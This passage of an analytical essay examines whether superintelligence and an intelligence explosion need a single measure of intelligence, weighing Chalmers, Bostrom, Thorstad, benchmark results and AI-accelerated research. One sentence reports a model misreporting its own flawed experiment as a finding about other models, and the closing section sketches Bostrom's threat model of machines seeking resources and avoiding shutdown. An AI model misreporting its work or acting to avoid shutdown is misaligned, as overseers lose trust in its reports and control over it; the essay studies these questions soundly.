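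Trade-offs would prevent one system from exceeding people in nearly every domain only if people were already close to the best that any design could achieve. One of Hoel's readers described this limit as a boundary, where a mind can improve at one thing only by getting worse at another. A mind well inside the boundary can improve at everything, and the reader thought people might be a long way inside. The reader added that a machine could choose its own trade-offs, perhaps giving up skill at throwing stones at mammoths to predict the stock market better. Losing a skill like that wouldn't matter under Bostrom's definition. But nobody knows where the boundary is, so this reply shows only that Kelly's rule does not rule out a superintelligence.

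*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates dominance with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power, among other things. According to the post, every major-league centre fielder is vastly better than its author at all of these skills, and therefore better at playing centre field.

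The baseball players also show why trade-offs need not prevent dominance. Extra muscle may help a player hit the ball further but slow his running, yet a professional who has made that compromise still beats an amateur at both. A commenter on the post said that we know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them objectively, and asked whether we understand the components of intelligence as well. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have verified that a machine dominates people, but it is no reason to think that a machine couldn't.

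Kelly also made the stronger claim that a general-purpose unit can't outperform specialised ones. One recent result counts against this. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the model beat most of the AI systems that engineers had built to control robots. It did not beat all of them, so the best specialised system may still outperform a general one at its own task.

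### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Hoel's argument, which he first published in July 2017 and later updated in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, appeals to a result in mathematics. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems about search methods, which Yudkowsky had also cited. A search method examines possible solutions one at a time, learns how good each one is, and uses what it has learned to choose the next. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

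Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where f is a problem (a way of assigning values to solutions), m is the number of different solutions examined, d is the list of values found, and the sum covers every possible f. If all possible problems count equally, every method therefore has the same average performance.

For example, three boxes stand in a row, and each may or may not contain a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements. One searcher always opens boxes 1 and 2, and another always opens boxes 1 and 3.

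| Where the prizes are | Number of arrangements | Opens 1 and 2 | Opens 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Only in box 2 | 1 | Finds a prize | Finds nothing |
| Only in box 3 | 1 | Finds nothing | Finds a prize |
| Anywhere else | 5 | Finds a prize | Finds a prize |

Each searcher succeeds in six of the eight arrangements, and no other plan for opening two boxes would do better. But suppose whoever fills the boxes never puts a prize in only the middle box. With that one arrangement removed, the first searcher succeeds in five of the remaining seven and the second in six. The second now dominates the first, because she does at least as well in every remaining arrangement and better in one.

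The theorems therefore rule out a mind that is better than others at every possible problem, and they imply that any method that works well does so because it suits the problems it meets. But they still allow a mind that is better than people at every problem people care about. Wolpert and Macready say in the abstract Hoel quotes that high performance on one class of problems "is offset by performance over another class", but the other class may consist of problems nobody will ever face. The theorems also apply to people. Averaged over all possible problems, a person searches no better than a lizard, but as the same reader of Hoel's pointed out, people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems in practice.

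Hoel knows that the theorems cover all possible problems without regard to how likely each one is, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which he supports with an analogy. A superorganism that was fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now would have to resist heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such a creature, but Hoel thinks nobody could build it. He thinks the same of a single brain or network that could play perfect Go, pick out two matching pixels in the noise on a television screen, tell a funny story, factor immense numbers and plan world domination.

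The comparison with a superorganism sets a much higher standard than Good or Bostrom did. The superorganism has to beat the champion of every species, while a superintelligence has to beat only people. People can't play perfect Go or factor immense numbers, so a superintelligence doesn't have to either. Many of an animal's trade-offs also come from having one body. No organism can be small enough to double its numbers in minutes and also large enough to hunt seals, but a computer can run different programs for different tasks.

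Hoel also mentioned research by Julian Togelius, who designs programs that play computer games. In one of Togelius's comparisons, none of the simple programs did well across all the games. This result was stronger evidence in 2017 than it is now. In his update, Hoel grants that individual AI agents do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules. He expects to see AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime, but still considers true superintelligence impossible.

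### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

In December 2025, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. In his view, people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. They are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play. Computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

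Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. He called a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he considered human brains and large AI models approximately general in this sense. He also found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

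The two men disagree partly about the word "general", which appears in neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's 2014 definition (page 22 of his book). If LeCun is right that people are specialists, a machine has fewer domains in which it must exceed them. His remark about cats suggests that sight and movement might be the hardest, since animals have been evolving them for far longer than people have been doing calculus. Agility matters little to Good's definition, which covers only intellectual activities, but a machine that couldn't make sense of what it saw would have trouble with surgery, engineering and much of science.

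Hassabis's reply also doesn't establish that a superintelligence is possible. It concerns what a system could learn in theory, while Bostrom was interested in what a system can do in practice. A system that could learn any one thing might still not be better than the best people at nearly everything at once. Hassabis was also not describing existing machines, which he has called "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, January 2026).

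Later in 2026 LeCun offered a different test. According to The Decoder, he suggested that real intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, and that language models therefore aren't intelligent. Language models have since become very good at one test of this kind, ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments to find out how they work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9%, and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that it was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

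### A machine with many specialised parts

A system can be general because it contains many specialists. Kelly describes the human mind as a society of minds that handle tasks such as deduction, spatial reasoning and short-term memory. His comparison with industrial machines is misleading here. A vehicle that was also a crane and a lathe would probably do all three jobs badly, because the parts would interfere with one another. But storing a chess program next to a translation program makes neither worse and mainly requires more storage.

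A system made of specialist programs still has to coordinate them. Someone negotiating to buy a power station needs law, engineering and persuasion in the same conversation. A machine with a superhuman program for each could fail if its persuasion program classified a vague answer about maintenance as politeness and didn't pass it to the engineering program. Coordination is therefore another domain in which people might stay ahead, and Hoel argues that large integrated systems are hard to build.

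An experiment at Anthropic suggests that large-scale coordination is possible. One engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from scratch. The Hindustan Times reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and that the result boots on a laptop. The work was all software engineering, so it required a narrower mix of skills than the negotiation would.

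### A profile in place of a total

We need a machine's results in each domain to judge how close it is to exceeding people in nearly all of them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such a profile in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took ten domains from a psychological theory of human abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each domain counted for 10% of the total score, and the standard was a well-educated adult. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

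A machine that was mediocre at everything could get the same total. A reader of Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) mentions a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. Dominance is a stricter standard still, because one serious failure rules it out. Even a machine that scored 100% would only match an educated adult, which is far less than Good or Bostrom required.

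Newer models score at or near the top of many mathematics and science tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found errors in all of them. GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected questions in each set within four attempts. Some of the models' apparent weakness in physics was therefore due to errors in the tests.

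Results in vision vary much more. *FlowBench* (2026) tested judgements about where objects are in real scenes, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks such as counting tangled loops or faces in a picture.

| Task | Model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer, or further left | GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Whether objects are within a given distance | GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 71.3% |
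| Counting loops, faces and regions, and similar tasks | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |

*FlowBench* offers only a rough comparison because the people and models answered different subsets of its questions. People also beat the models on its simulated scenes. The counting results date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and include only three people. But the gap in counting was very large, and Claude Fable 5, which is stronger than GPT-5.5 on many tests of reasoning, scored only 3.5%. "Vision" is evidently too broad to be one domain, since one model can judge distances better than people while another can hardly count loops.

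*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, looked for simpler failures using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The five best models each answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they also had to be right on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception was involved in 73% of all wrong answers.

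Even a fairly consistent model could lose that much. If it had a 97% chance of answering correctly each time and its errors were independent, it would get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time. People also make mistakes, so a fair test of dominance would hold both to the same standard of consistency.

### Work that needs judgement

Unlike exams, much of what people do at work has no answer key. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

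The two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

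By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index, a single number that summarises benchmarks well but does not reflect their 17-point difference in this kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that neither they nor four other models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

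Other tests of professional judgement support the same conclusion. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts assessed models' answers to decisions that European executives might face, and the best models answered barely more than half of even the easiest questions satisfactorily. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often human judges consider a machine's work at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects.

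Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), a post on his blog One Useful Thing. He asked it for original research, and it chose a question, found the data and wrote a paper he thought better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. When he asked for a website about a famously hard poetry course, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed such problems in minutes, but only after he pointed them out.

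### Whether the gaps will last

These results show that no model on the market in late 2026 meets Good's definition or Bostrom's. They are much weaker evidence about later systems, since people choose many of the tests because current models do badly on them. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that some model had already failed. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its list when Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on most first attempts. If testers keep dropping the tasks that machines master, machines will keep falling short on the remaining tests even as the number of things people do better shrinks.

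Some of the weaknesses are also shrinking quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the index first appeared. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of their games at its basic difficulty. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) describes significant progress on the exam over a similar period. Princeton CITP expected roughly this pattern, in which machines would pass people in one dimension after another, with a long period when machines and people were each better at something.

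If Kelly's trade-off were the main obstacle, progress in one domain should tend to make a system worse in another. GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted, a fault he had thought models no longer had. Yet Fable 5.2 does about as well on most of the benchmarks OpenAI chose to publish, and much better at Epoch's work. Fable also costs far more to reach the same scores. The trade-off here may be between ability and price, and a developer with more money can avoid it.

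A more serious obstacle would be an important ability that hardly improved for years, despite developers' efforts, while the others improved. Learning from experience is one candidate. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it. People rely on this ability whenever they take up work they haven't been trained for. Good's plan to educate his machine also depended on it.

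## Whether an intelligence explosion needs a single scale

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would follow once somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. He put the argument in one sentence, but it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
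4. Each new machine can in turn design a better one.
5. Therefore, after enough rounds, machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 and requires only dominance. Good didn't defend step 4, but the philosopher David Chalmers gives an argument for it in *The Singularity* (2010). If the machine can design something better than anything people can design, and people designed the machine, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, as long as the successor is better than its maker at design and not just at something else.

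This reasoning needs no measure of intelligence, but it doesn't establish how large the improvements are. Suppose people have a design ability of 1, the first machine has 1.5, the next 1.75 and the one after that 1.875. Each machine is a better designer than its maker, and the series can continue forever, but no machine reaches 2. If designing a computer as small and efficient as a brain requires an ability of 2, no machine in the series can do it.

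The numbers are only labels. Replacing each number x with 1 ÷ (2 − x) turns the series into 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which looks like an explosion. But the machines haven't changed, and they still can't design the small computer.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one far ahead of people, so in a sense humans are left behind before the first one designs anything. The later rounds of design matter if they take machines much further, and quickly, but the five steps don't establish that the gains would be large or fast.

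### Chalmers's argument with a measure of intelligence

Chalmers begins by assuming that every system has an intelligence value. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as she is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades of that. He allows that a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop the process.

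To get from AI to AI+, developers need a method they can easily improve. Chalmers thinks programming and machine learning qualify. Ordinary human reproduction doesn't, because it produces human-level intelligence but parents can't refine it to produce geniuses.

Chalmers argues that AI+ will lead to AI++ because each machine can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed step, δ. Because many equal steps might not add up to the required gap, he suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as some multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the series passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

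The argument therefore depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis requires a scale with meaningful ratios. Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He proposes considering only measures that match our intuitions well enough. But our intuitions about ratios are unreliable, as the disagreement over Einstein's place on Yudkowsky's line showed.

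### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

In a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", Chalmers replaces intelligence with two particular capacities, G and H. His revised argument has three premises:

1. G amplifies itself. When a system has more of G, its ability to create systems with G is greater in at least the same proportion.
2. People can create systems with more of G than they have themselves.
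3. G correlates with H, a capacity we care about, so that large enough increases in G bring increases in H.

He concludes that unless something intervenes, G will explode and H will explode with it. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people have a programming ability of 100 and can create a machine with 110, that machine can create one with at least 121, which can create one with at least 133.

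Chalmers no longer has to combine programming, persuasion and poetry into one number, but he still needs a scale for programming. Premise 1 compares ratios, so changing the scale can also make it fail. On a logarithmic scale, the abilities 100, 110 and 121 become 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The first gain is then 2.07% and the second 2.03%, so the gains shrink even though the machines haven't changed. To avoid this, one can name a programming task and count the generations it takes to produce a machine that can do it.

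Premise 2 has become much easier to defend since 2010. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested at coding and optimization tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Doing well at such tasks is closer to creating a better programmer than anything Chalmers could cite, though it isn't the same thing.

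Premise 3 is uncertain because a machine might become a superb programmer without becoming a good negotiator. Chalmers notes that G need only correlate with the ability to create systems that have H, which makes the premise easier to satisfy. For instance, a machine that programs brilliantly but can't count tangled loops might still write a program that counts them.

Premise 1 is the weakest. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thinks it more likely that people or machines will choose not to continue. He defends the premise by arguing that Alan Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing's designs led to the computer while the average person's led to "nothing of importance".

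In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many generations. He also questions whether the difference between Turing and an average person was small. Without a scale for design ability, neither side seems able to settle that question.

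But Chalmers doesn't need the gains to continue for ever. If a hundredfold increase in G would be enough, premise 1 has to hold only until G has increased that much, and only for one type of system that people know how to build.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom presents the growth of machine intelligence as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Yudkowsky's optimization power is a different quantity, measured in bits. Recalcitrance is the amount of design effort it takes to improve the system by one unit. The shape of the growth depends on how Bostrom's two quantities change as the machine improves.

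| Design effort | Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Rises by the same amount each month |
| Proportional to intelligence | Constant | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Proportional to intelligence | Halves whenever intelligence doubles | Becomes infinite within a finite time |

Bostrom's most dramatic example is of the last kind. According to Thorstad, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures fit a machine that initially contributes as much to its own design as its developers do.

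*Superintelligence 6* lists Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to be low. A machine that could read at a human level might quickly absorb the whole internet, its owners could buy it far more hardware, and a single missing insight might make everything else work. But a participant in the reading group thought developers would probably have used the internet and plenty of hardware already by the time they reached human level. If they had, those gains would no longer be available when the takeoff began.

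Bostrom also expects design effort to rise steeply after the crossover, when the machine does most of the work of improving itself. The post illustrates how far an ordinary company is from this point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast.

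### What a change of scale can alter

Bostrom's equation needs a scale, because a rate of change is a distance on a scale divided by a time. The following table shows the same imaginary series of machines on three scales. The series starts at the human level in chip design. Scale B counts the doublings on scale A, and scale C is 1 − 1/A, where A is the number on scale A.

| Week | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C | Can design a complete new chip without help |
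|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.88 | No |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 | Yes |

Growth is exponential on scale A, linear on scale B and levelling off on scale C, although all three scales put the machines in the same order. If the design effort doubles every week, recalcitrance is constant on scale A, because the weekly gains also double, but it doubles every week on scale B, because the gains stay the same. Whether recalcitrance will fall as machines improve therefore depends on which scale is chosen.

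A change of scale can remove even infinite intelligence. If one replaces each value I in Bostrom's example with −1 ÷ I, a machine that would have reached infinity after 18 months reaches 0 instead. On either scale, the machine would still pass every level in the model before the 18 months are up.

The last column of the table is the same whatever scale one uses. The machines go from the human level in chip design to designing a complete chip alone in four weeks. A forecast of an explosion can likewise list abilities and give a date for each. One could check such a forecast, and the abilities could arrive in any order. But it would be a weaker claim than Bostrom's, because a date for one ability implies nothing about what comes after it without a further argument.

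Forecasts about speed can still use numbers, since speed has a physical unit. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose computer designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months, so an unlimited number would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process. It would also stall if factories couldn't build each new computer as quickly as the programs designed it.

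### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much better a machine would become at improving itself if it put its work into self-improvement. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to an average of k new ones. Such a reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if all the neutrons had appeared immediately. A machine's growth would similarly depend on both the size of its gains and how soon it could use them. Rewriting its own software might take hours, but building a new chip factory would take years.

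Yudkowsky described three possibilities. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In his version, the return on work is only the natural logarithm of the amount done, so a million units of work would return about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those would add about 0.00001 more. If k is just above 1, the world economy speeds up gradually as machines do more of its work, the view he attributed to Hanson. If k is far above 1, one machine improves itself so fast that everyone else is left behind.

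He found some support for the last possibility in human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain didn't seem to become exponentially harder. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also assumes that the two improvements were roughly the same size, which requires a way to measure them. The argument for a fizzle has the same problem, since whether returns are logarithmic depends on the unit of performance.

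Neutrons are easy to count, and Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't offering the reactor as an argument about machines. But one could avoid needing a unit of intelligence by measuring both the investment and the return in hours of research. If a machine spends 1,000 hours improving its software and this saves 1,200 hours of equally difficult research in the next round, it has gained 200 hours. This works only if the hours are interchangeable, so that an hour saved on testing code, for example, can be used to find new ideas.

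### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that anybody has given good enough reasons to expect machines to improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent quantity, and he acknowledges that Chalmers may be able to do without that assumption.

He first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and many advocates expect faster growth. It is fair to demand such evidence from anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase. The demand has less force against a forecast that machines will go from matching the best chip designers to clearly beating them within a year, which might involve only a modest improvement.

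Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold. Thorstad uses this fall against Bostrom, whose most dramatic example assumes that computers had improved at a similar pace with roughly constant effort. This correction is the most damaging of Thorstad's points, and it doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence because transistors can be counted.

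Harder problems don't necessarily slow progress, though, because successful research can also increase the number of researchers. Suppose each doubling of AI software's efficiency takes 41% more work than the one before, but also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. The second doubling then takes about 71% as long as the first, so progress accelerates. If each doubling instead takes four times as much work as the last, the second takes twice as long as the first, and progress slows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the fall in research productivity as evidence against explosive growth, but also reports the reply of researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that explosive growth only requires returns to diminish slowly enough.

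Thorstad's third reason for doubt is bottlenecks. If a process has ten equally long parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. He is right that one slow part can cap the gain, but a tenfold speedup would still allow a decade of research in a year. A bottleneck therefore rules out infinite growth more easily than it rules out enough growth to be dangerous or useful.

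Thorstad's fourth objection concerns physical limits. Transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips can take only so much energy before they overheat. Chalmers accepts that there are limits, but sees little reason to think that human thought is close to them. Neither point shows how much machines could improve before their progress had to slow.

The fifth objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power led only to linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

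The chess result depends on the scale. A program that gains 400 Elo points every few years improves linearly in its rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold with each gain. Thorstad invites his opponents to find measures that show exponential improvement, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure. The choice of measure doesn't make an explosion any more likely, but claims that intelligence grows sublinearly or exponentially both depend on it.

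### Returns to software research

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has tried to estimate whether AI research would speed up or slow down if AI did all of it. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers only software improvements, such as better training methods. Researchers can measure these by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance, so answering the question doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

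Forethought's later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a model in which the amount of computing stays fixed and the amount of AI research work is proportional to the level of the software. Better software supplies more researchers, who produce better software. As in the example of the 41% and the fourfold increase, whether progress speeds up depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

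Eth and Davidson concluded from past rates of improvement that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. They also examined two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the expensive computing often needed to test an idea. They found possible ways around both, partly because better algorithms make training runs and experiments more efficient.

The later paper imagines an AI company that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much thinking but no more computers for experiments. The paper predicts a significant acceleration, but not an extremely rapid and sustained one, and says that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence its results.

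The estimates of past returns are also uncertain. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both Forethought papers rely heavily on figures that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims like these rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends experiments.

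Better data could show whether AI software would keep improving faster once AI did the research, but not that the resulting systems would be better at everything. A model that reaches the same mathematics score with a hundredth of the computation may still be poor at judging which research is worth doing. If AI research requires that judgement, people will still have to supply it.

### Time horizons

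METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. If a model completes nearly all the tasks that take people an hour, half of those that take eight hours and few that take a week, its horizon is eight hours.

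In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. This is expected, since multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

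Hours have a zero and a unit, so it makes sense to say that horizons are growing exponentially, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is too. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work. With a horizon of 8 hours, it gets through an hour without one 91.7% of the time, and with a horizon of 16 hours, 95.8% of the time. The same improvement doubles the horizon and raises the hourly success rate by about four percentage points. The doubling is more useful to somebody who wants to hand over a two-day project.

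The horizon also covers only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures has clearly accelerated since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

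A rising horizon also doesn't show whether the improvement came from human researchers, larger computers or AI working on AI. Only the last of these is the feedback that Good described.

### Feedback inside AI companies

METR looked for that feedback at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing researchers and examining internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and they saw no sign of significant bottlenecks.

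This is closer to evidence of an intelligence explosion than a time horizon is. But the figure of 1.9 compares distances on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite index, and those distances depend on how the index converts scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

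Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right, most of that productivity had not yet turned into faster progress. They may have overestimated their productivity gain, spent the time they saved on less important work, or still been waiting for experiments to finish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports results for separate research tasks instead of combining them into one index. From March to October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%. Their success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that AI manages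 much shorter tasks in real research than METR's time horizons suggest, and that the gap is widening.

These results bear on Chalmers's first premise, that a capacity can amplify itself. Creating a better AI system requires monitoring, launching, coding and much else, so an agent that becomes excellent only at monitoring can't create its successor. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research, so in late 2026 part of every round depended on them.

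## Whether the arguments for danger need a single scale

An intelligence explosion would be dangerous only if the machines it produced had harmful goals and the means to achieve them. Bostrom argues that a very capable machine could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and that it could defeat people who tried to stop it. People also say that nobody could foresee its methods, or that it could solve any problem. Most of these claims require only that the machine have particular abilities, such as planning or persuasion.

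### Goals and ability

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the first claim the orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi.

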